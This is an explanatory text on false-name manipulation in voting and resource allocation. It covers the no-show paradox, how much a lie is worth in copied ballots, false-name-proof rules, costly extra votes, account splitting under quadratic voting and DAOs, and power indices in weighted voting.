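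Kardel later lowered the number of voters to 21, and Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that the exact number is 12. They described a voting rule as a list of logical conditions stating which option wins each possible election, then used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether all the conditions can hold at once. Even with seven voters and four options, a direct description would need more than 400 billion variables, so the researchers first treated elections with the same pairwise margins as one. For up to 11 voters and four options, the solver found a rule with both properties. For 12, it found a contradiction, which the researchers turned into a human-readable proof that covers all rules.

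A committee of 11 can therefore avoid the paradox by using a rule designed for the purpose. The rule the solver found agrees with maximin in 99.8% of cases, but maximin can fail with as few as seven voters. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees most with the voters' rankings and elects its top option, can fail with four.

Rules that do not always elect the Condorcet winner can have the same fault. Fishburn and Brams first noticed the paradox in instant runoff. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an instant-runoff election with 27 voters and five candidates in which one voter's fourth choice wins. If she adds 2 to 6 copies of her honest ballot, her second choice wins. With 8 to 18 copies, her last choice wins, because her second choice is now eliminated before her favourite, and the second choice's votes pass to the candidate she likes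 least. With 20 or more copies, her favourite wins.

The paradox may hurt someone who copies their ballot without knowing how others will vote, but it doesn't stop someone who can keep adding accounts. Two extra accounts made Ines's second choice lose, but five would have made A win. More generally, suppose a rule always elects an option that more than half of the voters put first. In an election with n voters, adding n − 1 copies of one voter's ballot then always elects that voter's favourite.

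### How many copies a lie is worth

Ines could have tried lying about her preferences instead of copying her vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that when three or more options can win, under every rule except a dictatorship a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. Berker and colleagues compare the effect of such a lie with that of honest copies, using a measure called manipulation leverage. It is the smallest number k such that k or more truthful copies always give a voter a result at least as good as her best lie. The definition includes larger numbers of copies because extra copies can backfire. The measure is worst-case, so it covers every possible election with a given number of voters and options and every way of breaking ties.

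One of their examples, here with 13 voters, shows how much the rule matters. Vera ranks four candidates A, B, C, D.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Vera | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

With four candidates, a first place is worth three Borda points. D wins with 27 points, while C has 26, B has 17 and A has 8. D also wins under instant runoff, where A is eliminated first, then C, then B. D is Vera's last choice, so she considers claiming to rank the candidates C, A, B, D. Under Borda, C would win with 28 points. Under instant runoff, C would have four first places instead of three, so B would be eliminated before C. B's three votes would pass to C, and C would beat D by 7 to 6.

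Vera could also defeat D by adding honest copies of her ballot instead of lying. If ties go against her, she needs two copies under Borda and 12 under instant runoff. Under Borda, each copy gives C one point and D none, so the first brings them level and the second elects C. Under instant runoff, the copies go to A and don't help C while A remains in the race. D keeps winning until Vera has added 12 copies, which give her 13 of the 25 votes and elect A.

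Berker and colleagues calculate the leverage of several rules for n voters and m options. A few of the values hold only for certain numbers of voters, but all of them hold for an election with four options and 1,001 voters.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 4 options and 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality (most first places wins) | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
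| Any anonymous rule that always elects a Condorcet winner | at least (n − 1)/2 for odd n | at least 500 |
| Maximin | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | 667 to 669 |
| Majoritarian rules | at least n − 2 | at least 999 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |

The figure for majoritarian rules applies to neutral rules that elect the voter's first choice when only one person votes. A neutral majoritarian rule that doesn't do this has infinite leverage, unless it always declares every option a winner.

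Under Borda with m candidates, m − 2 honest copies of a voter's ballot always match any gain from lying, however many other people vote. If she prefers C to D, her honest ballot already gives C at least one point more than D. A lie can raise that lead to at most m − 1 points, by ranking C first and D last, so it adds no more than m − 2. Each honest copy adds at least one. Under plurality, the number of copies needed can grow with the number of voters. Suppose a voter's favourite has no other supporters, while her second and third choices have 500 votes each. By voting for her second choice, she elects it by 501 to 500. Honest copies leave those two tied, so if the tie favours her third choice, she needs 500 copies for her favourite to win.

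No rule that is anonymous and onto (every option wins in some election) can improve on Borda's fixed limit. If such a rule has a single limit on leverage that holds for every number of voters, that limit is at least m − 2. The onto condition excludes rules that ignore some options. For example, a rule that discards all but three fixed candidates and applies Borda to those has a leverage of 1, however many candidates stand. The general construction of the proof came from a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Berker and colleagues rewrote it substantially and take responsibility for it.

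The theorem allows rules with lower leverage in small electorates. With five voters and ten options, plurality has a leverage of 2 and Borda has 8, but plurality's leverage grows without limit as more people vote. It is still unknown whether a rule's leverage can grow more slowly than in proportion to the number of voters. That would matter when options far outnumber voters, as when a few search engines rank thousands of web pages.

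A fixed limit is also useful when everyone can copy. Suppose a group lets each voter cast either one dishonest ballot or k + 1 honest ones. Under Borda with m options and k = m − 2, no voter can gain by choosing the dishonest ballot, whatever the others do. Under instant runoff or any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, no value of k guarantees this. For example, suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If all three are honest, each ranking has k + 1 votes and one voter gets her last choice. If C wins, that is the first voter. She can instead cast a single ballot for B, C, A. That ranking then has k + 2 votes against k + 1 for C, A, B, so B wins.

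Leverage expresses the value of a lie in copies, so it does not measure how easily copies alone can take over an election. It may be high only because copies achieve little. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, six others rank them B, C, A, and another six rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by 12 to 1. Adding ten honest copies of the first ballot leaves all three majorities unchanged, so a majoritarian rule returns the same result. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of C, the lone voter can get B elected by submitting the second group's ranking, which then has seven of the 13 votes. The rule has high leverage here because her lie changes the winner and ten extra honest votes do not.

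Low leverage does not mean that a rule is safe from copies. If Vera's election had 1,001 voters with nearly the same proportions, her lie would be worth two copies under Borda and up to 1,000 under instant runoff. But to elect A, her favourite, she would need almost as many copies under Borda (998) as under instant runoff (1,000 if ties went against her). Leverage also does not measure how often voters get a chance to lie, and several earlier studies found that such chances arise more often under Borda than under other rules. Where extra accounts are easy to open, low leverage may even encourage copying, because under Borda Vera can open two accounts and vote honestly from both instead of working out which lie would succeed.

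## Which voting rules give no reason to vote twice?

A supermajority requirement limits the damage that extra votes can do, but people still have a reason to cast them. A false-name-proof rule removes that reason. Such a rule is easy to design for identical votes if it doesn't have to meet any other requirement. For example, if the option with the fewest votes won, nobody would repeat a vote for their favourite, because even a single vote could only hurt its chances. Theorists therefore usually also require participation, which means that no voter does better by abstaining.

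### The rules that survive

Conitzer identified every rule that has both properties and is also anonymous and neutral. In his setting, voters submit full rankings, their extra votes may differ from their first, and the rule may use chance. All the rules that qualify work in the same way:

1. With a fixed probability k, ignore the votes and pick an option at random.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same option of the two, elect that option. If not, toss a fair coin between them.

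Only k varies. When k is 1 the votes never matter, and when k is 0 they matter as much as these rules allow.

Suppose 1,000 people vote for A and one votes for B, with no other options. The votes disagree, so A wins with probability 1/2, whatever the value of k. If k were 0 and the B voter had stayed at home, A would have been certain to win, so her vote halves A's chance. A's 1,000 votes have the same effect as a single vote would.

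The result can be stranger with three options. Suppose 1,000 people rank them A, B, C and one person ranks them B, C, A, with k = 0.

| Pair drawn | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 to 1 | coin toss |
| A and C | 1,000 to 1 | coin toss |
| B and C | 1,001 to 0 | B |

Each pair is equally likely, so A wins a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. B, the most likely winner, is the favourite of only one of the 1,001 voters. Even if all 1,001 ranked A first, A would lose whenever the draw left it out, which happens a third of the time with three options and four times in five with ten.

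### Why numbers cannot matter

The proof for two options is short. Let P(a, b) be the chance that A wins with a votes for A and b for B, where a is at least 1. If P(a + 1, b) were higher than P(a, b), one of A's supporters could gain by voting again from a second account, which violates false-name-proofness. If it were lower, one of the a + 1 supporters would do better by not voting, which violates participation. The two chances must therefore be equal. The same reasoning applies to B's votes. Therefore P(1,000, 1) = P(1, 1), and P(1, 1) is 1/2 by neutrality.

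Conitzer and Yokoo show case by case that the two-option rule with k = 0 gives a supporter of A no reason to vote twice, because only her first vote can make a difference. If nobody has voted for B, that vote makes A certain to win. If everyone else has voted for B, it forces a coin toss, and further votes add nothing. If both options already have votes, no vote she casts changes the outcome.

The rule deters copying by giving a single vote all the power that copies could have. Under simple majority rule, the lone B voter would need 999 extra accounts to force a tie with A's 1,000 supporters, but under this rule her own vote is enough. False-name-proofness removes the incentive to open extra accounts, but it does not protect a large group from one hostile member.

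The choice of rules is much less restricted if the only concern is lying. Conitzer and Yokoo compare Conitzer's result with Allan Gibbard's earlier result on randomised rules under which nobody gains by lying. Those rules include majority rule between two options, and a lottery that draws one voter and elects that voter's favourite. A voter can manipulate both with extra accounts, because each account adds a vote under majority rule and another chance of being drawn in the lottery.

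### Rules without a coin toss

Many groups would refuse to settle a vote by chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti study rules that always give the same result for the same ballots, and they require only protection against identical extra votes. They regard casting such votes as the simplest kind of manipulation, in which someone keeps refreshing a web page and clicking the same option.

Even this weaker requirement, combined with participation, means that duplicate ballots can't change the result. Suppose someone adds a copy of Ruth's ballot. Under false-name-proofness, Ruth can't prefer the new result. Under participation, she can't prefer the old one, because another voter with the same ranking would then have done better to stay away. Since Ruth is never indifferent between two options, the two results must be the same. The result therefore depends only on which rankings people submit, not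 on how many people submit each one.

Anonymity follows from this. If Tom joins the vote with the same ranking as Ruth, the outcome stays the same, and it also stays the same if Ruth then leaves, so it makes no difference which of them votes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a planner who wants to follow the views of one public figure on X. If that person has no account, an impostor can open one under the same name and control the decision. The example assumes that anyone can use any name, so the theorem would not apply to a platform that verified the public figure's identity.

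An anonymous deterministic rule in turn cannot be neutral. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Now rename A as B, B as C, and C as A. The three rankings are the same as before, although different voters hold them, so an anonymous rule must return the same winner. A neutral rule must return the renamed winner, which is a different option. Conitzer's rules avoid this contradiction because they can give all three options an equal chance.

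A rule that doesn't use chance must therefore favour some options. For example, a group could fix the order A, B, C in advance and elect the earliest option that anyone ranks first. Copying a vote achieves nothing under this rule, but adding a different vote can. Suppose Ruth ranks the options C, A, B and the only other voter ranks B first. B, her last choice, wins. If she opens a second account and ranks A first from it, A wins.

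Very few voting rules prevent a voter from gaining by adding ballots that differ from her honest one. Any rule that does so and also satisfies participation gives voters no reason to lie. False-name-proofness means that a voter can't gain by adding a dishonest ballot to her honest one. Participation means that she can't then gain by withdrawing the honest ballot, so the dishonest ballot alone is no better for her than the honest ballot alone. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore limits the rule to at most two possible winners, because the only alternative is a dictatorship, which isn't anonymous. One such rule elects A unless every voter prefers B. It differs from Conitzer's rule in that A wins whenever Conitzer's rule would toss a coin.

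### Choosing several things at once

The results are slightly better when a group chooses a set of things and each voter's preferences are separable. This means that adding something a voter likes to any set improves it for her, and adding something she dislikes makes it worse.

| Neighbour | Wants |
|---|---|
| Ana | bench, pond |
| Ben | bench |
| Carla | bench, pond |
| Dev | bench, swing |
| Eve | bench |

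Fioravanti and Massó, whose work Bonifacio and Fioravanti extend, proved that if a rule is false-name-proof and strategy-proof and can produce any possible set, each object needs either just one vote or everyone's vote. The neighbours get the bench, the pond and the swing if one vote is enough, but only the bench if the vote must be unanimous. The requirement can differ between objects, such as one vote for a bench and unanimity for a pond.

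Only a quota of one vote or of everyone's vote gives no reason to vote twice. Suppose the pond needed three votes out of five and had two. Ana could open a second account and bring it to three out of six. To stop her, the quota among six voters would have to be at least four. But suppose Dev also wanted the pond, so that it passed with three votes out of five. Ben could then open a second account and vote against it, leaving it with three out of six, too few to pass. Setting the quota high enough to stop supporters from copying their votes therefore gives opponents a reason to copy theirs.

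These requirements are easy to explain and involve no chance, but they are extreme. With a quota of one, a single neighbour can impose a pond on four others, and with unanimity she can block a pond the other four want. A group might accept a quota of one for a cheap addition that people can ignore, and unanimity for something that can't be undone.

If the group gives up strategy-proofness and worries only about identical copies, it has more rules to choose from. One rule that Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe counts each distinct wish list once and adopts an object that appears on more than half of them. The neighbours have three distinct lists: bench and pond, bench alone, and bench and swing. The pond is on only one, and Ana gains nothing by repeating her list. But if she uses extra accounts to submit two more lists, one with only a pond and one with a pond and a swing, the pond is on three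 of five lists and the rule adopts it.

Separability is a strong assumption. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would like to hire either Borda or Condorcet but expects chaos if the department hires both. Suppose she ranks hiring Borda alone first, then Condorcet alone, then nobody, then both, while everyone else wants only Condorcet. If one vote is enough to hire a candidate, her vote for Borda leads the department to hire both. If hiring requires a unanimous vote, the department hires nobody. In both cases she would have done better to abstain, because the others would then have hired Condorcet alone.

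Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may have any preferences over sets, no rule satisfies false-name-proofness and participation while also treating all objects alike, allowing every set to win and depending only on each voter's favourite set. They also show that the positive results do not extend beyond separable preferences, because adding any non-separable preference to those allowed makes at least one rule that had all five properties lose one of them.

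### What a small cost per vote changes

The results so far assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that a voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs c. There are two options, and each voter values a win for her side at 1 and a loss at 0, so c is a fraction of what winning is worth to her. If winning is worth $100 to her and an extra account takes $1 of effort, c is 0.01.

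Suppose other people have cast a votes for A and b for B. A supporter of A casts her free vote, which brings A to a + 1. A second vote would raise A's chance by P(a + 2, b) − P(a + 1, b), and that is also what the vote is worth to her. She has no reason to cast it if

P(a + 2, b) − P(a + 1, b) ≤ c.

If this holds for every possible count, buying several extra votes brings no net gain either, because t extra votes cost tc and raise A's chance by at most tc. When c is zero, the condition and participation together imply that the two chances are equal, as in the earlier proof.

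The condition allows A's chance to rise gradually with its lead. The most responsive rule that Wagman and Conitzer found starts from an even chance and adds c for every vote of the lead:

P(a, b) = 1/2 + c(a − b), up to a maximum of 1,

when A is level or ahead and both options have at least one vote. If only one option has votes, it wins outright. No rule that meets the conditions can favour the leader more strongly, since neutrality sets the chance at 1/2 in a tie and each further vote may add no more than c.

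Conitzer and Yokoo give the example of c = 0.01, where an option that is one vote ahead wins with probability 0.51, one that is 25 ahead wins with probability 0.75, and one that is 50 ahead is certain to win. In the vote of 1,000 to 1, A is certain to win as long as c is at least about 0.0005, so even a tiny cost reverses the worst result of the costless case.

Chance decides the vote only when the lead is below 1/(2c). Because such a close result is rare in a large electorate, the probability of electing the majority's choice tends to 1 as the number of voters grows, for any fixed c above zero. Wagman and Conitzer prove this assuming that each voter independently prefers A with the same probability. Wagman (2009) gives the full proof, which uses the central limit theorem, in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*.

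How large the electorate must be depends on c. The hardest case is one where each voter is equally likely to prefer A or B. The smaller side then wins about this often:

| Voters | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 42% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 42% |

If c is ten times smaller, the electorate must be 100 times larger to keep the same reliability. For a fixed number of voters, the rule approaches a coin toss as c approaches zero, unless the vote is unanimous. The rule is much more reliable when there is a clear majority. For example, if c is 0.01 and 600 out of 1,000 people prefer A, A is certain to win because it leads by 200 votes.

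The method is harder to apply with more options. For three options, Wagman and Conitzer found the most responsive rule, but only by assuming that every option has at least one vote and that voters care only about whether their favourite wins. For four or more, they give an upper bound on how often the leading option can win and a way to compute a good rule for a given cost and limit on votes.

### Sharing the bill

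The result also depends on each voter paying for her own extra votes. Suppose an extra vote costs c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. One more vote for A would raise A's chance of winning by 0.15, which equals the cost to a single buyer. But if A's two supporters split the cost, each pays 0.075 and gains 0.15.

To prevent this, an extra vote may add no more than c divided by the number of supporters who could share its cost. The most responsive rule under this condition gives the leading option a chance of

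1/2 + c(1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

The sum depends mainly on the ratio of a to b, so a larger electorate no longer helps. If 60% of voters prefer A and c is 0.1, A wins only about 54% of the time, whether there are a thousand voters or a billion. In the vote of 1,000 to 1 with c = 0.01, A's chance of winning falls from certainty to about 57%. Wagman and Conitzer assume that supporters can make binding agreements to share costs, which would be hard for strangers but easy for an organised campaign.

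### How realistic are the assumptions?

Conitzer's theorem assumes that accounts are free, which is too pessimistic for most sites. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that the usual theory of auctions and elections in effect assumes that a second identity has infinite cost. Research on sybil attacks usually assumes that one attacker can create identities free or at a finite cost, while everyone else is honest.

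Charging for each identity does not deter copying unless the rule takes the cost into account. In an example from Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to their identities, and each identity costs 0.1. Someone who faces three other identities gets 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. Majority rule has the same weakness. A single vote can raise an option's chance of winning by 1/2 when there is a tie, so the rule is false-name-proof only if the cost of each extra vote, c, is at least 1/2.

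Wagman and Conitzer's rule requires only that the organiser know a lower limit on c, and voters' costs may differ as long as none falls below it. But c depends on the stakes as well as on the price of an account. If a company would gain a million dollars from a result and accounts cost a dollar each, its c is one in a million. A safe rule would then have to leave every lead below 500,000 votes partly to chance. If the organiser instead assumed that c was 0.01, each account would be worth up to 10,000 dollars to the company. Wagman and Conitzer use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, as an example of the effort an account requires. That part of the cost falls as software gets better at passing such tests.

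The theorems also set a demanding standard, because a false-name-proof rule must leave no gain from extra votes even for a voter who has seen all the other ballots. Wagman and Conitzer suggest studying a weaker standard, under which extra votes must not benefit a voter on average, given how that voter expects others to vote. This could help where extra votes take money or effort to cast, or where they can backfire, as in the no-show paradox. It would not help in a majority vote between two options with free accounts, because extra votes never backfire there.

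The standard may be too lenient in treating other people's votes as fixed. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that some games that are otherwise safe from extra identities become vulnerable if a player can publicly commit those identities to a strategy before others respond. Their examples are economic games such as competition between producers, so the result may not apply to elections.

The theorems apply when the organiser has no evidence beyond the ballots. An organiser who knows something about which accounts belong to the same person, for instance from users' social connections, can do better than any rule on Conitzer's list.

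### If the vote will take place anyway

Conitzer and Yokoo agree that a presidential election should not take place over the internet, but they expect organisations to keep running online polls, even where nobody can check identities, because the organisers value convenience more than they fear manipulation. The New Seven Wonders election drew great attention despite its irregularities, and its organisers had already begun a follow-up on natural wonders. The continued use of such polls is a good reason to look for better rules, though an organiser who puts convenience first may not want a rule that sometimes elects the less popular option.

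Conitzer and Yokoo think limiting accounts by IP address is unlikely to work, since many people can share an address. Conitzer also tried to design a memory test that a person could pass once but not twice, but in trials no version was reliable enough to use. More promising options are to raise the cost of accounts, use social networks, or check only some of the voters.

Checking some voters can restore majority rule. If A leads B, the organiser asks A's voters for proof of identity until it has asked one more voter than B has votes. If they all supply valid and distinct proof, A wins. Otherwise, the organiser removes the accounts that did not respond and starts again with the remaining votes.

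Suppose A leads by 60 to 40, so the organiser checks 41 of A's voters and leaves 19 unchecked. One person could have changed the result with extra accounts only if she controlled at least 21 of A's votes. If she controlled 20 or fewer, A would still have won without her extra votes. Since only 19 accounts are unchecked, at least two of hers must be among the 41, and she can prove her identity for only one of them. The organiser removes the others and counts again.

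In the vote of 1,000 to 1, the organiser needs to check only two people to declare A the winner. The organiser must check a larger share of the winner's voters as the result gets closer, and all of them after a win by a single vote. Honest voters who refuse to identify themselves lose their votes, which could change a close result.

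## What is gained by dividing preferences among several accounts?

In the elections discussed so far, every extra account brought a full vote. Other systems give an account influence according to the resources behind it, such as shares, tokens or voting credits. Someone with 100 credits who opens three more accounts has four accounts but still only 100 credits. The extra accounts help her only if the rule gives more total influence to credits split among four accounts than to the same credits held in one. Splitting a fixed weight is therefore a different manipulation from adding full-weight accounts, although in both cases an outsider may see only several accounts that report different preferences.

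### Why only proportional influence is neutral

Let f(x) be the influence of an account with resources x. Someone who has x + y can keep it all in one account or put x in one and y in another, so she has no reason to prefer either only if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

If this holds for all amounts, twice the resources bring twice the influence, a third of the resources brings a third of the influence, and the same reasoning applies to every other fraction. As long as more resources never reduce influence, the amounts in between must fit the same line, so influence must be proportional to resources, with f(x) = cx for some constant c.

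Splitting resources among accounts increases total influence under a concave rule, where each further unit of resources adds less influence than the one before, while merging accounts increases it under a convex rule, where each further unit adds more. For example, if influence is the square of resources, two people with 50 credits each have a combined 5,000 units of influence, but 10,000 if they pool their credits in one account. "One account, one vote" is an extreme case of a rule that favors splitting, because every account has the same influence regardless of its resources, and ten accounts have ten times as much as one.

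The same choice arises when a bankrupt firm has $300 left and owes $400 to one lender and $200 to another. Suppose the larger lender can transfer half of its claim to a subsidiary and so present two claims of $200. Its total payment depends on the rule:

| Rule | One claim of $400 | Two claims of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim gets the same payment | $150 | $200 |
| Every claim takes the same loss | $250 | $200 |
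| Payments are proportional to claims | $200 | $200 |

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) treats resistance to splitting and resistance to merging as separate requirements. A family of rules satisfies each one, but satisfying both is much harder. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) finds that, among the rules in its class that depend only on the size of each position, only proportional division satisfies both.

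Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, apply similar reasoning to contests in which people or AI agents take turns improving a public best score. If the sponsor pays $100 a point, someone who raises the score from 4 to 14 earns $1,000, whether in one step or two and under one name or two. She would have a reason to split her work into smaller steps if each step earned a $50 bonus, and to use a second name if there were a second prize. When Zanolini and Le replayed one track of a real contest, they found that the prize schedule would have let the winner of one period collect $9,600 instead of $6,000 by entering the same work under two identities. They do not claim that anyone did this.

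If an organisation can't tell who owns which account, it can make influence proportional to wealth so that nobody gains by splitting, but then someone with 100 times the wealth has 100 times the influence. If it gives large holders less than that, they have a reason to split their holdings among many accounts.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is the best-known attempt to reduce the influence of voters with large holdings. A voter pays V² credits for V votes, so ten votes cost 100 credits and an eleventh costs 21 more. People who care only a little stop buying early, so the number of votes each person buys reflects how strongly they feel. Lalley and Weyl's economic case for the system assumes that each person has one verified account.

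With 100 credits in one account, a voter has 10 votes. If she instead puts 25 credits into each of four accounts, she has 5 votes in each and 20 in all. In general, a voter who divides w credits evenly among n accounts has √(nw) votes. An uneven division gives her fewer, because each credit added to an account adds fewer votes than the one before.

Some supporters of quadratic voting on blockchains argue that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show that fees reduce the gain but leave the underlying problem in place. Suppose our voter must pay one credit for every account she uses:

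| Accounts | Votes from 100 credits, no fee | Votes from 100 credits, fee of 1 per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 50 | 43.3 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 50 |
| 80 | 89.4 | 40 |

With the fee, she does best with 50 accounts, each with one credit left for voting. For a voter with w credits and a fee of c per account, the best total is about w/(2√c) votes. At the same fee, someone with 10,000 credits can therefore get 5,000 votes by splitting, against about 100 from one account. A hundredfold increase in wealth gives a splitter a hundred times the votes, compared with ten times for an honest voter. Doubling the fee would reduce every splitter's votes by about 30%, so the richest splitters would keep the same relative advantage over the rest.

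If people can open several accounts, no rule for converting an account's balance into votes can stop influence from growing at least in proportion to wealth. Suppose a rule gives some votes to an account with a balance of m. Someone with a thousand times that amount, plus the fees, can open a thousand such accounts and cast a thousand times as many votes, however the rule treats larger balances.

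Bennett and colleagues estimated the effect on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. They recalculated the ten most recent completed votes from each of five DAOs under several rules. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need tokens worth about $303 million on average to match all the honest votes if each token carried one vote. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who splits tokens among accounts would need about $75,000, including fees, or roughly 1/4,000 as much. In a single account, the same $75,000 would supply only 1/259 of the votes required. Because an account's votes grow with the square root of its tokens, an attacker with only one account would need about 259² times as much money, or roughly $5 billion, which is far more than under one vote per token.

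These figures assume that honest members each keep their tokens in one account and don't vote in greater numbers when they notice an attack. If the large honest holders also split their tokens, the attacker would again have to match their wealth. Small holders could not protect themselves this way because fees would use up most of their holdings. An attacker also doesn't need fake accounts if real holders will cooperate. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that colluding members gain from quadratic voting much as someone who splits tokens does, and that the rule amplifies the votes of small accounts, which may be cheaper to bribe.

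A fee that rose with each additional account could stop splitting, but the organisation would have to know which accounts have the same owner. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of verified people among a proposal's supporters, or a second vote in which every token counts equally. The second vote would restore the full price for the attacker, but it would also let the largest token holders block whatever they dislike, which quadratic voting was partly supposed to prevent.

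### When every account has the same length

A recommender may scale each account's ratings so that someone who rates thousands of items doesn't outweigh someone who rates ten. One method divides an account's ratings by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that every account has length 1.

Suppose Leo is equally interested in four unrelated topics and rates each 1. His ratings have length 2, so scaling them to length 1 gives his account a weight of 0.5 on each topic. If he opens a separate account for each topic, each account's ratings have length 1, so he has a weight of 1 on every topic. This doubles his influence on all four topics without changing or exaggerating any of his opinions.

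| Leo's accounts | Total weight on each topic |
|---|---|
| One general account | 0.5 |
| Four specialised accounts | 1 |
| Four copies of the general account | 2 |
| Four specialised accounts that share the weight of one | 0.25 |

Leo gains influence from having more accounts, not from specialising them. If the system gave each of his four specialised accounts a quarter of the normal weight, he would have less influence than with one general account. At normal weight, four copies of his general account would give him more influence than four specialised ones, because scaling by length gives a general account a total weight of 2 across the four topics and a specialised account a total of 1. If the system instead scaled each account's weights to add up to 1, either set of four accounts would give him a total weight of 1 on each topic.

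Specialised accounts are still better for some purposes. Many nearest-neighbour recommenders measure the similarity of two accounts by the angle between their ratings, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Leo's general account has a similarity of 0.5 to someone who cares only about chess, and his chess account has a similarity of 1. The chess account can therefore become one of that person's nearest neighbours in cases where the general account might not, however many times Leo copies it. His four specialised accounts also look like four people with nothing in common, which helps him if the system discounts accounts that agree too often.

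### Two rankings that move one majority

Under majoritarian rules, accounts that submit different rankings can achieve something that no number of identical rankings can. Consider two accounts, one of which ranks three options A, B, C and the other C, A, B:

| Pair | First account | Second account | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | two votes for A |
| A and C | A | C | none |
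| B and C | B | C | none |

Two accounts can together add two votes for A over B without changing the margin between any other pair of options. A single complete ranking can't do this, because it places one option above the other in every pair. With any number of options, the first account ranks A, then B, then the rest in any order, and the second ranks the rest in the reverse of that order, followed by A and then B.

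McGarvey introduced the method in 1953 to prove that every pattern of pairwise majorities, including cycles, can result from some set of rankings. Debord later extended the result to the sizes of the majorities. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) explains that the construction handles each pair independently, so any set of margins is possible if they are all even or all odd. McGarvey's method needs two voters for every pair of options, or 90 voters for ten options. Fewer are often enough, but *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) shows that five voters cannot produce every pattern on 22 options.

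The construction is most useful to a manipulator who wants a cycle. Suppose a club will adopt whichever of three plans beats both others, and will change nothing if no plan does. Ties go to the plan that comes first alphabetically. Of the honest members, 51 rank the plans A, B, C and 50 rank them C, B, A, so A beats both B and C by 51 to 50. Mira wants the club to change nothing, and she has two accounts.

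If she submits the same ranking from both accounts, some plan still wins. Two ballots for C, A, B make C the winner, and two for B, C, A make B the winner. More copies would not help her in this election, because enough copies to reverse one majority would reverse every majority that disagrees with her ranking, and her top option would win. But if she submits C, A, B from one account and B, C, A from the other, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 52 to 51. No plan beats both of the others, so the club keeps things as they are.

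Each of Mira's ballots is an ordinary ranking, but together they express a combination of preferences that no single ranking could. However, she would still need more than 100 accounts to overturn a majority of 100 votes, and she has to know the margins well enough to choose the right contest. If she only wanted A to win, identical ballots with A at the top would work better, because they help A against every opponent.

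The advantage also depends on the club requiring complete rankings. Suppose it asked instead for separate votes on A or B, B or C, and C or A. Mira could then vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A from one account. Splitting these votes among three accounts, one pair each, would gain her nothing because the totals would be the same. She would gain only by voting more than once on the same pair, which is ordinary copying.

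### When splitting costs power

In weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes and a proposal passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. Shareholder meetings often work this way. If members join the supporters one at a time, the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's power as the share of possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

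Suppose three members have 2, 1 and 1 votes. With a quota of 3, the member with 2 votes is pivotal if she comes second or third, so her power is 2/3. If she splits into two accounts with one vote each, each of the four accounts has power 1/4, so her total falls to 1/2. With a quota of 4, every member must agree, so she starts with power 1/3, and the same split raises her total to 1/2.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, found how far this can go. If one of n members splits into two accounts, their combined Shapley–Shubik power lies between

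2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1)

times her original power. She can therefore almost double it, but in a large body she can also lose nearly all of it. With three members, the limits are half and one and a half times her original power. The quota of 4 in the example reaches the upper limit. Three members with two votes each and a quota of 5 reach the lower one, because a member who splits in two goes from 1/3 to 1/6.

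Splitting into more accounts can produce larger gains or losses in power. Suppose two members have five votes each, and one splits into five accounts with one vote each. If the quota is 10, all six accounts have a veto, and the splitter's power rises from 1/2 to 5/6. If the quota is 6, the other member needs the support of only one of the five accounts, and the splitter's power falls from 1/2 to 1/6. In the model of *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), several large voters may split at the same time, but their combined Shapley–Shubik power can't exceed twice their share of the votes.

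Whether splitting increases a member's power can also depend on how power is measured. The Banzhaf index counts the groups of supporters that would reach the quota only if the member's votes were added, and weights every group equally, regardless of the order in which supporters join. Suppose one member has two votes, four others have one each, and the quota is 5. If the first member splits her votes between two accounts, her combined Shapley–Shubik power falls from 2/5 to 1/3, but her combined Banzhaf power rises from 5/17 to 1/3. The indices can also differ widely on how power is distributed. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, reports that a permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member on the Shapley–Shubik index and about 10 times on the Banzhaf index.

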